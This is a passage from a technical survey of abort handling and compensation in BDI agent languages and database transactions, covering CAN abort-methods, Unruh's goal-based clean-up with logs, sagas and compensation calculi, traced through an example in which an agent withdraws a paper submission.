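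Let $v$ be the identifier of the enclosing task and $P_w$ the program $P$ translated with $w$ as its context. With the arguments of $\mathrm{Goal}$ in the order used above, the translation of $\mathrm{FAb}(P, P_F, P_A)$ is

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\mathit{newid}(v,w);\ {+a(w)};\\
&\mathrm{Goal}\bigl(\neg a(w),\ \ \mathit{san}(w)\lor f(w),\ \ (P_w;\,{-a(w)}) \triangleright {+f(w)}\bigr)\\
&\quad\triangleright\ \bigl(((?\mathit{sa}(w);\,P_A)\triangleright P_F);\ {-a(w)};\ ?\mathit{false}\bigr)
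\end{aligned}
$$

The first line creates the identifier $w$ and records that the task is active. The second line runs $P$. The third contains the clean-up, which runs only if the $\mathrm{Goal}$ on the second line fails. There are three ways this can go:

- If $P$ succeeds, the program deletes $a(w)$. That makes the success condition of the $\mathrm{Goal}$ true, and no clean-up runs.
- If $P$ fails, the program adds $f(w)$ and the $\mathrm{Goal}$ fails. The test $?\mathit{sa}(w)$ then fails too, because nobody is aborting the task, and the agent runs $P_F$.
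- If the agent aborts the task, $\mathit{san}(w)$ becomes true as soon as nothing beneath the task is active. The $\mathrm{Goal}$ fails, $P$ disappears, the test succeeds and the agent runs $P_A$.

After either kind of clean-up, the program deletes $a(w)$ and runs the test $?\mathit{false}$, which always fails, so the plan counts as failed. If the agent has aborted only this plan, it tries another plan for the parent goal. If the abort came from an enclosing task, deleting $a(w)$ can make $\mathit{san}$ true for that task, and the rules for $\mathrm{Goal}$ then end it before the agent can select an alternative plan.

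An $\mathrm{FAb}$ can enclose any program, not just a whole plan body, so a programmer could write the clearance plan differently:

$$!\mathit{send};\ \mathrm{FAb}(\,!\mathit{wait}(r);\ ?r = \mathit{yes},\ \ \mathrm{nil},\ \ !\mathit{cancel}\,)$$

The agent now cancels only after it has sent the request. But if the abort arrives between the sending of the request and the start of the $\mathrm{FAb}$, nothing cancels the request. The original version instead sometimes cancels a request that doesn't exist. An unnecessary cancellation usually does less harm than a missed one, which is a reason to keep the whole plan inside the $\mathrm{FAb}$.

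### Tracing the paper submission

Suppose Alice is still writing, and her manager still has the request, when she learns that she cannot travel. Four identifiers are active: $1$ for the submission plan, $2.1$ for the parallel branch that handles clearance, $3.1$ for the branch that tracks the writing, and $4.2.1$ for the clearance plan itself. Each parallel branch has its own identifier because the translation wraps it separately.

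| Change | What the agent does |
| --- | --- |
| The agent adds $\mathit{abort}(1)$ | $\mathit{sa}$ is now true for all four tasks, but $\mathit{san}$ only for $3.1$ and $4.2.1$ |
| $\mathit{san}(3.1)$ holds | It stops tracking the writing and deletes $a(3.1)$ |
| $\mathit{san}(4.2.1)$ holds | It stops waiting for the manager, cancels the clearance request and deletes $a(4.2.1)$ |
| $\mathit{san}(2.1)$ holds | It ends the clearance branch and deletes $a(2.1)$ |
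| $\mathit{san}(1)$ holds | It drops the rest of the submission plan, cancels the paper number and deletes $a(1)$ |

The two branches run in parallel, so the agent may stop tracking the writing before or after it cancels the request, but the paper number always comes last. Harland and colleagues describe the same abort in nine steps because they count each report of failure and each dropped goal separately.

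Taken literally, however, the 2007 translation fails if an abort-method calls a plan that has its own clean-up. The agent runs the cancellation in the context of the clearance branch, $2.1$. If the plan for cancelling a request also contains an $\mathrm{FAb}$, it gets a new identifier such as $5.2.1$. The agent has already decided to abort its ancestor $1$, and nothing beneath $5.2.1$ is active, so $\mathit{san}(5.2.1)$ is true from the start and the agent aborts the cancellation before its first step. The same happens if the method contains parallel steps or a $\mathrm{Goal}$.

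This contradicts the paper's statements that abort-methods can be arbitrary programs and that the agent never aborts them. A simple repair seems to be for the translation to run each method in a context with no aborted ancestor. The parent would still wait, because $a(4.2.1)$ stays in place until the method ends. The 2015 translation avoids part of the problem by inserting the abort-method without translating it, so the abort signal does not affect the steps written directly in the method.

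### When one parallel branch fails

In the 2007 translation, the failure of one parallel branch causes an abort of the other. With $w_1$ and $w_2$ as the identifiers of the two branches, the first branch of $P_1 \parallel P_2$ becomes

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\mathrm{Goal}\bigl(\neg a(w_1),\ \ \mathit{san}(w_1) \lor f(w_1),\ \ (P_1;\,{-a(w_1)}) \triangleright {+f(w_1)}\bigr)\\
&\quad\triangleright\ \bigl({+\mathit{abort}(w_2)};\ {-a(w_1)}\bigr)
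\end{aligned}
$$

and the second branch is its mirror image. After both have ended, the program tests $?(\neg\mathit{abort}(w_1) \land \neg\mathit{abort}(w_2))$.

If Alice finds a fatal flaw in her results, the writing branch fails and adds the abort signal for the clearance branch. The agent stops waiting for the manager and cancels the request. Both branches have now ended, so the agent runs the final test. The test fails, and the failure passes to the submission plan, whose failure-method cancels the paper number.

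A branch that goes wrong records the problem and ends normally, and the program fails only at the test that follows. This is necessary because CAN treats parallel steps as a conjunction. Under the rules in the 2015 article, if either branch fails, the whole parallel step can fail at once, discarding the rest of the other branch, including any clean-up it has left to do.

The 2015 translation doesn't wrap parallel branches in this way. When Alice finds the flaw, the failure of the writing branch also ends the clearance branch, and the request stays with her manager. The paper number also stays in the registry, because the 2015 specification gives the submission plan an empty failure-method.

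An abort from above can run into a related problem. In the 2015 translation, a plan fails once it has cleaned up. If the writing branch finishes cleaning up first, the printed rules allow the whole parallel step to fail while the clearance branch is still cleaning up. One short message might be sent in time, but a longer clean-up procedure could stop halfway. The worked traces don't show this problem. In them, the aborted writing branch appears as an empty program, which would not make the parallel step fail, so the prototype may treat an aborted branch differently from the printed translation.

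Harland and colleagues left the sibling abort to future work because a branch may contain fallbacks. That is a good reason not to react to every abort inside a branch, but in the 2007 translation a branch adds $f(w_1)$ only when its entire program has failed, including any fallback. In $(G_1 \triangleright G_2) \parallel G_3$, for example, $G_3$ would keep running until both $G_1$ and $G_2$ had failed. It remains open whether the agent could sometimes stop $G_3$ earlier, for instance when it already knows that $G_2$ will not work. That would need the further analysis of the goal-plan tree that Harland and colleagues call for.

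### When a goal succeeds early

A goal can come true while a plan for it is still running, as when a new company policy gives Alice clearance automatically. The plain rules for $\mathrm{Goal}$ would drop the plan immediately and leave the request in place. The 2007 translation replaces $\mathrm{Goal}(\varphi_s, \varphi_f, P)$ with two parallel programs, after it has created an identifier $w$ and recorded it as active:

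$$\bigl(\mathrm{Goal}(\mathit{san}(w),\ \mathit{false},\ P_w);\ {-a(w)};\ ?\varphi_s\bigr)\ \parallel\ \bigl((\varphi_s \lor \varphi_f \lor \neg a(w)) :: {+\mathit{abort}(w)}\bigr)$$

The program on the right waits until the goal has succeeded or become hopeless, then adds the abort signal. The plans beneath the goal clean up in the usual order. When they have finished, $\mathit{san}(w)$ becomes true, and the program on the left ends by testing whether the goal succeeded. In Alice's case it did, so the agent cancels the unnecessary request and carries on with the submission. The translation needs the waiting guard $::$, its only addition to CAN, because of this construct.

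Cleaning up after every early success can also do damage. In the 2015 version of the example, the clearance goal succeeds as soon as the agent believes the reply was positive, but the plan still has to test the reply and record that the paper is clear. Under the 2007 rule, the manager's approval could abort the plan before it took those two steps, and the agent would then cancel the clearance it had just received. The problem does not arise in the 2007 example, where clearance is an event with no success condition. According to a footnote in both papers, an abort-method can detect the circumstances and act accordingly, so the programmer could make the method check for a positive reply before cancelling anything.

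In their 2011 paper on goal states, Thangarajah and colleagues treat early success differently than in their earlier work. A goal enters an "aborting" state if its success or failure condition becomes true while a plan is running. In that state, the agent runs the abort-methods and accepts no other commands for the goal until they finish. However, the formal rule for aborting removes the goal from the agent's set of goals without a clean-up step. Thangarajah and colleagues call this semantics nearly complete.

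By the 2015 article, a plan stops without clean-up when its goal succeeds. In the article's example, Alice's promotion does not achieve the clearance goal, unlike the policy change in the 2007 paper. The promotion only makes the in-condition of the first plan false, so the agent aborts that plan and still cancels the request.

In cases of early success, the abort work also conflicts with an established idea of rational behaviour. Sardina and Padgham sketch a proof that a CANPLAN2 agent that starts out pursuing no achieved or impossible goals will never pursue any. According to them, such an agent gives up a goal only when the goal has succeeded, become impossible, or lost its purpose because a goal above it has ended or can be pursued another way. For example, an agent that is buying soda because it is thirsty will stop if the shop has sold out and it can buy water instead. In all these cases,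 the agent drops the goal without any clean-up.

The two researchers are only partly right to call the work on aborting orthogonal to their own, meaning that the two lines of work should combine without interfering. An agent that cleans up after an early success has to keep part of the plan running after the goal has come true, so its translated $\mathrm{Goal}$ ends when $\mathit{san}(w)$ holds, rather than when $\varphi_s$ does. A theorem like theirs, applied to the translated program, would guarantee that the agent stops when the clean-up beneath the goal has finished, but not that it stops when Alice has her clearance.

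### What the translation costs and what the prototype tested

The translation's main advantage is that it produces an ordinary agent program, whose meaning follows from the existing rules of CAN. Harland and colleagues conclude that any language with AgentSpeak-style rules could use it without extra mechanisms. The language would still need equivalents of $\mathrm{Goal}$, the waiting guard and parallel steps, and the 2007 paper notes that Jason's language lacked parallel subgoals at the time.

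The 2015 translation also makes programs larger, typically adding three goals and three plans for each original goal and its plan. One added goal runs the original plan and watches for aborts, while the other two watch for suspension and resumption. Every ordinary step also gets a guard called $\mathit{ready}$, which becomes false for the whole subtree as soon as the agent decides to abort, so only clean-up can run there. The article gives no timings, so the effect on running time in practice is unknown.

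In 2007, the authors planned to implement their approach in SPARK, one of the platforms compared earlier, and said that the paper would be the basis for SPARK's abort handling. This probably explains why their 2015 table lists SPARK as having an abort-method. They describe running only Orpheus, the Prolog prototype. The 2011 version had about 700 lines, and they tried it on the robot rescue. The 2015 version has 1,100 lines, including an interpreter for CAN, the translation and some code specific to Alice's example. On each cycle, Orpheus processes new events, checks whether to abort, suspend or resume any goal, and then takes one step in each parallel branch.

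Besides a normal run, the 2015 article reports five cases, in which the agent aborts the submission, suspends it, resumes it, aborts it while it is suspended, or aborts only the clearance plan after Alice's promotion. In the straightforward abort, the agent cancels the request and then the paper number, as the procedure requires. In the promotion case, it cancels the request and registers the form without interrupting the writing.

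In the trace of the straightforward abort, the agent still believes afterwards that it has requested clearance and allocated a paper number. In a real system, the clean-up would need to update these beliefs too, because a later plan that relied on them would be using false information. When the agent aborts a submission that is already on hold, the trace shows it cancelling the request and the number again, after cancelling both during the suspension. This is harmless if the cancellations are idempotent, meaning that doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once.

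Harland and colleagues say the prototype shows the "operational correctness" of their mechanisms on the case study, but five runs on a single small tree are limited evidence for that claim. They leave proofs to future work because including them would make the article much longer.

A useful proof would show that the agent runs the abort-method of every active plan exactly once, that no parent cleans up before its children, and that no ordinary step of an aborted task runs after the signal. It would also need to cover parallel branches that clean up at the same time, where the printed 2015 rules seem weakest. The runs in Orpheus do not test that case, because only one of the two parallel branches in Alice's tree has anything to clean up.

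## Clean-up stated as goals and driven by a log

A programmer who writes an abort-method chooses the clean-up steps in advance and has to allow for every point at which the plan might stop. In 2004, Amy Unruh, James Bailey and Kotagiri Ramamohanarao argued that useful clean-up steps are difficult to specify ahead of time in complex, changing domains. They proposed that the designer state only what should hold after a task stops, and that the agent find a plan to achieve it when the task stops. They called this goal-based semantic compensation. It is "semantic" because the agent tries to put right what the task's effects meant to the people and systems involved, without restoring the earlier data.

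For Alice's clearance request, the two kinds of instruction compare like this:

```
plan-based:  if the agent aborts the clearance plan, run !cancel

goal-based:  if the agent gives up on clearance, achieve
             "no clearance request for this paper is pending"
```

The goal-based version doesn't specify a cancellation, so the agent could email the manager, phone her office, or do nothing if the request never went out. An agent that treats a clean-up goal like any other goal will first check whether it already holds, so the manager won't get a cancellation for a request she never received. This check depends on accurate beliefs. With the outdated beliefs in the Orpheus trace, a clean-up goal would have led to another cancellation.

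### A separate component for handling failure

In Unruh's design, each agent has a failure-handling component that sits beside the part of the agent that does its ordinary work. The component follows the agent's tasks and keeps its own data structures on their progress. When a task fails or someone cancels it, the component goes through these steps:

1. It applies strategy rules, which determine whether the agent should retry the goal, compensate for what it has done, or give up.
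2. It looks up the clean-up goals that the designer attached to the task.
3. It passes those goals to the agent, which pursues them with plans from its own library.

An application's designer supplies the clean-up goals but does not have to write the procedure that handles failures. That procedure is the same for every task, which should make an agent's reaction to failure more predictable.

The component and the agent exchange only goals, so the design doesn't depend on how the agent works inside, and the agent need not be a BDI agent. However, Thangarajah and colleagues point out that the component requires the same meta-level facilities as their own abort-methods, so the agent must be able to inspect its current goals and react to events such as the adoption of a goal or the failure of a plan. They also note that the component's operation is described as a protocol that moves between states,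 without a formal semantics like the one they gave for CAN.

Other researchers handle exceptions in separate agents that monitor the others. Unruh's component, like abort-methods, handles them inside the agent that did the work. That agent has the most information about the task, but it can't clean up if it has crashed. Later work by Unruh's group therefore combined the component with checkpoints, which are saved copies of an agent's state, and with pair processing, in which a backup process takes over from one that has crashed.

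### Stabilization goals and compensation goals

The designer can attach two kinds of clean-up goal to a task. A stabilization goal requires immediate, local clean-up that returns the agent to a known, stable state. A compensation goal requires actions that make up for what the task has already done. For example, if the mail server rejects the clearance request, a stabilization goal might be that the request form is closed, so that the agent can open it again. The compensation goal would be that no request is pending.

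The agent pursues a compensation goal only when it aborts the task. If the component has the agent retry a failed goal and the retry succeeds, the agent does not compensate, because Alice has the clearance she wanted and there is nothing to make up for. Compensating before each retry would also confuse other people, since the manager might receive a request, a cancellation and the same request again.

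The agent runs a plan's failure-method before it tries another plan for the same goal. If it had a second plan for the submission, the first plan's failure-method would already have cancelled the paper number, and the second plan would have to start by getting a new one. With Unruh's rules, the agent could keep the old number until it gave up on the submission altogether.

Skipping compensation is safe only if the successful attempt reuses or replaces whatever the failed attempt left behind. Suppose the manager does not answer in time, so the agent asks her deputy, who grants clearance. The agent does not compensate because the goal has succeeded, but the request to the manager is still pending. The designer could use a stabilization goal to withdraw it, although withdrawing a request from another person goes beyond local tidying. A compensation goal for the first attempt alone would fit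 better, but then the designer has to think about individual attempts, much as whoever writes a plan's failure-method does.

### The paper submission with clean-up goals

The paper submission comes from the plan-based work, but it is easy to restate in these terms. The notation below is only illustrative.

```
goal: paper number N allocated
  compensation:   the registry lists N as obsolete

goal: clearance obtained
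  stabilization:  the request form is closed
  compensation:   no request for this paper is pending

strategy rules
  a message did not go through   -> retry, at most twice
  the manager refused            -> stop trying and compensate
  someone cancelled the goal     -> compensate
```

These few lines cover three situations that required separate care in the Jason version:

| What happens | What the agent does about clearance | What it does about the paper number |
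| --- | --- | --- |
| The mail server rejects the request | Closes the form and sends the request again | Keeps it |
| The manager refuses | Nothing, because no request is pending any more | Has the registry list it as obsolete |
| Alice cannot travel | Withdraws the request by whatever means is available | Has the registry list it as obsolete |

In the second row, the agent must stop believing that a request is pending as soon as the manager replies. The designer could ensure this by defining a request as pending only if the agent has sent it and has received neither a reply nor confirmation of a withdrawal.

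In the third row, the agent should again withdraw the request before it cancels the number, but the goals don't specify an order. The agent could work backwards through its past actions, which gives the right order here because it obtained the number before it sent the request.

The agent also needs to know that there is a number to cancel, and which one, even though it finished allocating the number long before Alice changed her mind.

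### Why the agent needs a log

Unruh, Bailey and Ramamohanarao (2006) made logging central to the approach in a conference paper, *A Logging-Based Approach for Building More Robust Multi-agent Systems*. In a longer article, *Building more robust multi-agent systems using a log-based approach* (2009), they claim that robust agents need an execution log and that logging and recovery should be part of an agent's architecture. They argue that a log lets an agent repair goals it has already completed as well as those it is still pursuing.

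A completed goal can need repair because its purpose has gone, as with the paper number, or because its result did not last. Suppose the manager grants clearance and then withdraws it a week later, after a client objects to the abstract. By then the clearance goal has succeeded, its plan has ended, and the submission plan has moved on. An agent with a log could find the entry for the clearance goal, see that the submission depends on it, and pursue that goal again. Without a log, the programmer would need to write a plan that reacts to the withdrawal, identifies the affected submission, and selects a response.

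To support repairs like these, a log entry would have to record the action's name and details (which number, which manager), the goal that the task served, and whether the task succeeded. If another agent did the work, the entry should identify that agent.

A log also has drawbacks. It records what the agent did, but the world may have changed since. Alice may have cancelled the paper number herself, so the agent has to check the log against its current beliefs before it acts. The log keeps growing, and someone has to decide when the agent no longer needs to repair what an entry records. Once the conference has published the paper, the agent should not have the paper's number listed as obsolete just because Alice drops a larger goal that included it.

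### Adding knowledge step by step with APLR

The 2009 article introduces APLR, a language in which designers specify how agents should handle problems. The infrastructure provides a default method, and the designer adds facts about the application, such as what changes a goal's status and how to compensate for it. Unruh and colleagues intend APLR to let designers do this incrementally, so that the agent handles problems in more sophisticated ways as the designer adds more facts.

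For Alice's agent, the increments might go like this:

1. With no added knowledge, the agent has its log and the default method. It has no way of knowing that an unused paper number matters to the registry.
2. The designer specifies that a withdrawn clearance counts as a clearance not obtained. The agent can now recognise that a completed goal has come undone.
3. The designer adds a compensation goal for the paper number. The agent can now clean up after an abandoned submission.

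Abort-methods are optional too, so a designer can also improve a plan-based agent one plan at a time. But an abort-method can be any program, while APLR allows only particular kinds of declaration. This restriction makes a specification easier to check, but the language may not be able to express an unusual repair.

Unruh and colleagues implement APLR by translating the default method and the designer's facts into plan rules like those of 3APL, another BDI agent programming language. Thangarajah and colleagues similarly translated abort-methods into ordinary CAN. Unruh's group had to extend the plan rules to support logging, whereas the addition to CAN was a construct for waiting.

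### Tasks that agents delegate to one another

If the company's registry has its own agent, Alice's agent delegates the allocation of the paper number to it. The registry's agent may take steps that Alice's agent knows nothing about, such as reserving a folder in the archive. Alice's agent therefore has to ask the registry's agent to compensate, and that agent's own failure-handling component works out which steps this requires.

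The two agents need a protocol for such requests. A cancellation might arrive while the registry's agent is still working or long after it has finished. That agent might fail and have to decide whether to retry or report back, or it might be unable to compensate. Unruh, Bailey and Ramamohanarao argued in 2004 that delegated tasks need flexible protocols for these cases, and that the failure-handling components should conduct these conversations separately from the application's ordinary messages. Developers can then design the protocols without changing the application.

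The agents have to coordinate, for example on retries. If each allows two retries, Alice's agent may ask the registry three times, and the registry's agent may try three times per request, so an allocation that can never succeed would be attempted nine times. A protocol can prevent this by having the registry's agent report whether it has already retried.

In Unruh's approach, designers specify the compensation goals beforehand, even for delegated tasks. Lessner (2010), in *An Agent Based Approach for the Decentralised Compensation of Business Processes*, instead has the agents negotiate a commitment to a suitable compensation strategy, either to decide themselves or to help people decide. The approach is for production processes that involve several companies, where the conditions under which a partner will compensate can change and can depend on one another, and people often put considerable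 effort into sorting them out. Liu, Li and Wang, in *Goal-Capability-Commitment Based Context-Aware Collaborative Adaptive Diagnosis and Compensation*, similarly argue that commitments fixed at design time may not suit groups of agents that have to keep adapting. Negotiation would help if the registry charged for late cancellations, for example, since Alice's agent might prefer to keep the number for another paper.

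### Evidence that logging helps

The abstract of the 2009 article reports an implementation but no experiments or measurements. Some figures are available for a recent system, *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026), which adds log-based recovery to agents controlled by large language models (LLMs) rather than to BDI agents. Developers can switch it on without changing the agent's code.

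WSO2, the software company where three of the four authors work, describes the procedure. The system logs all of the agent's actions. If an action fails, the system retries it when the fault seems temporary, and otherwise looks for an alternative. It compensates for the successful actions in the log, in reverse order, only if retrying and alternatives have both failed. Unruh's design also retries before compensating, but this system looks up a compensating action for each logged action, which is closer to a saga than to a clean-up goal. It can find these actions in a configuration file, through the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting LLMs to outside tools), or by asking an LLM.

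Perera and colleagues tested the system on two benchmarks, τ-bench and REALM-Bench. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, they report that on complex problems it was at least 1.5 to 8 times better than leading methods in which an LLM handles the recovery, both in response time and in use of tokens, the units of text that an LLM processes. This is evidence that a fixed procedure with a log can be faster and use fewer tokens than having a model work out each recovery. The results don't show how often the clean-up left things in an acceptable state, and the comparison did not include a BDI agent that relies on its own intentions.

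When the agent writes to the log also matters. In *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026), LLM agents put each action in a shared log before they carry it out, so that separate programs can vote to stop it. The same order would help Alice's agent. If the agent logs a request only after sending it, an abort between the two steps can leave a request that is missing from the log. If it logs the request first, the log will contain the request, but the agent may not have sent it and has to check before cleaning up.

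### Whether a BDI agent needs a second record

Separating what to repair from how to repair it can save work. Two plans can achieve Alice's clearance goal, and a single clean-up goal covers both. If a programmer adds a third plan that asks the deputy, the same clean-up goal still applies. But the plan library must include a way to withdraw the request, so some of the work moves from the clean-up specification to the library. Separation also lets designers use the same failure-handling component with different kinds of agent. When clean-up code is mixed into the plans, changing the retry policy can mean editing many plans.

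Thangarajah and colleagues reply that their semantics also separates ordinary execution from failure handling, even though it attaches clean-up to plans. Their abort-methods can post goals too. For example, the clearance plan's abort-method posts `!cancel`. This meets much of the argument about choosing the means at run time. The argument about saving work remains, because the programmer still has to attach the method to every plan that sends a request.

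Their main objection is to the component's data structures, since a BDI agent already has a record of its goals and running plans that it can inspect. They say their approach uses these existing structures for both aborts and failures "without additional overhead". They argue that the strategy rules are also unnecessary, because the failure- and abort-methods contain the instructions, and default handlers at the meta-level can determine whether the agent retries.

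The claim about overhead is hard to reconcile with their translation, which adds beliefs just to keep track of tasks. They mention in a footnote that programs could instead read this information directly from the intentions through meta-level predicates. That would fit their argument better but only work on platforms that give programs this access.

The reply is stronger for work in progress than for completed work. The agent's intentions show which plans are running and how they depend on one another, and a separate copy could get out of step with them. But once a subgoal has succeeded, neither the intention nor the translation's beliefs keep any trace of it, so they don't show that Alice has a paper number. The agent can still cancel the number if the programmer has recorded it as a belief and written the parent's abort-method to use it, but that belief is a small log that the programmer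 maintains by hand.

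## Compensation borrowed from database transactions

A programmer who stores a belief so that the agent can later cancel a paper number is doing by hand what a database does automatically. Databases log every change so that they can undo unfinished work. The term "compensation" comes from research on what to do when changes cannot be undone this way.

### Atomic rollback and where it stops working

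A transaction is a group of reads and writes that a database treats as one operation. Suppose the registry allocates a paper number by creating a record and raising the department's count of live papers from 41 to 42. If the system crashes between the two writes, the database uses its log to restore the old values. This rollback makes the transaction atomic, meaning that either all of its writes take effect or none do.

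Putting the old values back is safe only because transactions are also isolated. The database locks whatever a transaction has changed until the transaction commits, when its changes become permanent and visible to others. Other transactions can't have read the 42 or added to it, so restoring the 41 doesn't affect them.

Long tasks don't fit this arrangement. If the whole submission were one transaction and took Alice six weeks, the lock on the count would stop her colleagues from getting a paper number until she finished. Long transactions also deadlock more often, waiting in a circle for each other's locks. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, in *Sagas* (1987), cite an analysis by Jim Gray in which the frequency of deadlock grows with the fourth power of transaction size, so doubling the size would make deadlock sixteen times as frequent.

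If the database releases the lock early, it can no longer undo a change by restoring the old value. Suppose a colleague gets a number after Alice and the count rises to 43. Restoring 41 would wipe out the colleague's paper as well as Alice's. Subtracting one gives the correct count, 42. This subtraction is a compensation. Garcia-Molina and Salem make the same point about cancelling a seat on a flight.

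Effects outside the database are even harder to handle. A rollback cannot restore the hour that Alice's manager spent on the clearance request, and a lock cannot keep the manager from acting on the request before the transaction commits.

### The saga guarantee

Garcia-Molina and Salem split a long job into steps $T_1, \ldots, T_n$, each of which is an ordinary transaction that commits on its own, and pair the steps with compensations $C_1, C_2, \ldots$. The system guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

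$$T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_n \qquad\text{or}\qquad T_1, \ldots, T_j, C_j, \ldots, C_1 \quad \text{for some } 0 \le j < n.$$

In Alice's saga, she gets a number, requests clearance and then submits. If the submission fails, the system withdraws the request and then cancels the number. The last step needs no compensation, because the saga is over once it commits.

In a saga, the failed step needs no compensation because a failed transaction leaves nothing behind. An agent's failed action may still have effects. For example, the mail server may deliver the clearance request but lose the connection before confirming it, so the agent records a failure even though the manager has the request. An agent that followed the saga rule literally would cancel the number but leave the request with the manager.

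A saga can also recover by continuing from a save-point, a stored record of how far the job has got. After a crash, the system compensates back to the latest save-point and runs the remaining steps from there. Garcia-Molina and Salem call this forward recovery. If there is a save-point before every step and each step eventually succeeds, the saga needs no compensations. Papers on BDI agents use "forward recovery" to mean taking new clean-up actions instead of restoring an old state. In that sense, even a saga's backward recovery is forward recovery, because every compensation is a new action.

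A saga gives up isolation. Suppose the department may have only three live papers at a conference, two are already registered, and Alice takes the third place. Her colleague Bob asks his agent for a place, the registry refuses, and the agent enters his work in a workshop instead. A week later Alice withdraws. Her compensation runs correctly, but the department now has only two papers at the conference and Bob is still at the workshop. Garcia-Molina and Salem accept this, and their system does not try to notify or abort transactions that read a result before it was compensated.

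In *Handling Semantic Exceptions in the Large*, Rustogi, Wan and colleagues objected that such models depend on compensating methods that are "usually impossible to guarantee". They proposed agents that make commitments to one another. An agent that sends out a result commits to its accuracy, and if the result later changes substantially, the agent sends the new one to whoever used the old one. The registry's agent would therefore tell Bob's agent that a place had become free, but this would help Bob only if the conference were still accepting papers.

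### When a compensation is sound

Henry Korth, Eliezer Levy and Abraham Silberschatz formalized Bob's problem in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (1990). Let $T$ be the original transaction, $C$ its compensation, and $D$ the transactions that depended on $T$'s results. The compensation is sound if running all three ends in the same state as running $D$ alone, which would leave Bob where he would have been if Alice had never started.

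They also give a condition that is enough for soundness. Suppose $C$ completely undoes $T$ when nothing comes between them, and suppose $C$ commutes with every transaction in $D$, meaning that the order in which they run makes no difference to the final state. Then, writing transactions in the order in which they run,

$$T\,D\,C \;=\; T\,C\,D \;=\; D.$$

A plain count satisfies this, because adding one and subtracting one give the same total in either order. The limit of three papers makes the order matter, because Bob gets a number only if he asks after Alice cancels.

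The first supposition also fails for Alice's registry. Cancelling a number leaves a record that the number is obsolete, so $T$ followed at once by $C$ doesn't return the registry to its earlier state. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz allow for cases like this with a weaker test, in which the two final states need only be related in a way the designer chooses, such as being the same apart from obsolete numbers. Most clean-up by BDI agents could pass only a test of this kind, so the designer has to decide which differences to ignore.

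### Compensating part of a task, and in what order

A saga compensates either all of its completed steps or all those after a save-point. *Extending the Concept of Transaction Compensation* (Chessell, Griffin and colleagues, 2002) describes how a process can compensate some completed steps and keep others. Suppose Alice's agent gets a paper number, sends the clearance request and then books a copy editor. Alice puts the paper on hold but wants to keep the number and the editor's appointment. Returning to a save-point before the request would also cancel the booking, because the booking came later. Selective compensation can withdraw the request alone, but somebody has to know that the booking does not depend on the request.

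StAC is a formal language from the same collaboration between IBM and the University of Southampton. In StAC, $P \div Q$ pairs a step $P$ with its compensation $Q$, which is stored when $P$ finishes. A "reverse" command runs the stored compensations, and an "accept" command discards them. Once the conference has published Alice's paper, an accept discards the stored compensation that would cancel the paper's number.

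For steps in sequence, the stored compensations run in reverse. For parallel steps there is no single reverse order. In compensating CSP, which Butler, Hoare and Ferreira published in 2005 as an extension of Hoare's language for communicating processes, the rules amount to this:

$$
\begin{aligned}
(A_1 \div B_1)\,;\,(A_2 \div B_2) &\quad\text{stores}\quad B_2\,;\,B_1\\
(A_1 \div B_1) \parallel (A_2 \div B_2) &\quad\text{stores}\quad B_1 \parallel B_2
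\end{aligned}
$$

If Alice's agent gets the number first and then requests clearance and books the editor in parallel, it can withdraw the request and cancel the editor in either order or together, but it cancels the number last. The abort procedure of Thangarajah and colleagues uses the same order for tasks that are still active.

Compensation languages differ on what happens when one branch fails while another is still running. *Comparing Two Approaches to Compensable Flow Composition* (2005), by Bruni, Butler and colleagues, compares the options. One choice is whether to interrupt the running branch or let it finish. If Alice finds a fatal flaw in her results while the clearance branch is waiting, an agent that never interrupts would wait for the manager's answer before cleaning up. The other choice is whether each branch starts compensating by itself or waits until all of them have stopped.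 In either case, a branch that stops early still passes on the compensations for what it had finished, which the printed 2015 rules for abort-methods don't guarantee.

### Transactions inside a BDI agent

Paolo Busetta, James Bailey and Kotagiri Ramamohanarao brought transactions into the BDI model in papers such as *A Reliable Computational Model for BDI Agents* (2003). Their work draws on nested transactions, in which a transaction can contain sub-transactions. A sub-transaction can fail and roll back without ending its parent, and its changes become permanent only when the outermost transaction commits. This structure resembles a goal-plan tree, where a plan can fail without the goal above it failing.

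Rollback works well for beliefs. If Alice's first clearance plan fails, the agent discards the beliefs that the plan added, and the second plan starts from a clean state. But rollback can also remove the belief that the agent sent a request, while the manager still has the request. An agent that then pursued the clean-up goal "no request is pending" would find no pending request in its beliefs and do nothing. Beliefs about outside actions therefore have to survive the rollback, or the agent needs a log that rollback doesn't change.

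External Transaction Logic, a logic-programming language whose formulas describe transactions, builds this separation into its definitions. A formula is true of a sequence of states if the transaction can run successfully along that sequence. In Gomes and Alferes (2013), *External Transaction Logic with Automatic Compensations*, each state is a pair $(D, E)$, where $D$ is the agent's internal database and $E$ is the outside world. The agent can roll back $D$ but not $E$, so an action on the outside world has the form $\mathrm{ext}(a, b)$, which means "do $a$, and if something later fails, use $b$ to repair the effects of $a$".

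The clearance goal could look like this, with $\otimes$ for "and then":

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathit{clear} &\leftarrow \mathit{asked}.\mathit{ins} \otimes \mathrm{ext}(\mathit{send}, \mathit{withdraw}) \otimes \mathrm{ext}(\mathit{approved})\\
\mathit{clear} &\leftarrow \mathrm{ext}(\mathit{register}, \mathit{deregister})
\end{aligned}
$$

The first rule inserts the belief $\mathit{asked}$, sends the request and checks for approval. If there is no approval, the agent restores its database to the starting state, collects the outside actions it has carried out, and runs their repairs in reverse order. Then it tries the second rule. The whole history is

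$$(\{\},E_1) \xrightarrow{\mathit{send}} (\{\},E_2) \xrightarrow{\mathit{withdraw}} (\{\},E_3) \xrightarrow{\mathit{register}} (\{\},E_4).$$

The agent no longer believes $\mathit{asked}$, but the sending and the withdrawal stay in the sequence because they happened. In this logic, the sequence is a successful execution of $\mathit{clear}$, even though it includes a failed attempt and its repair.

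The language doesn't check that $b$ has anything to do with $a$. A programmer can pair the same action with different repairs in different rules and is responsible for choosing the right one. When the agent collects its past actions, it skips those with no repair attached, so it treats an action whose repair was forgotten the same as one that never needed a repair.

### Deriving the repair from a description of actions

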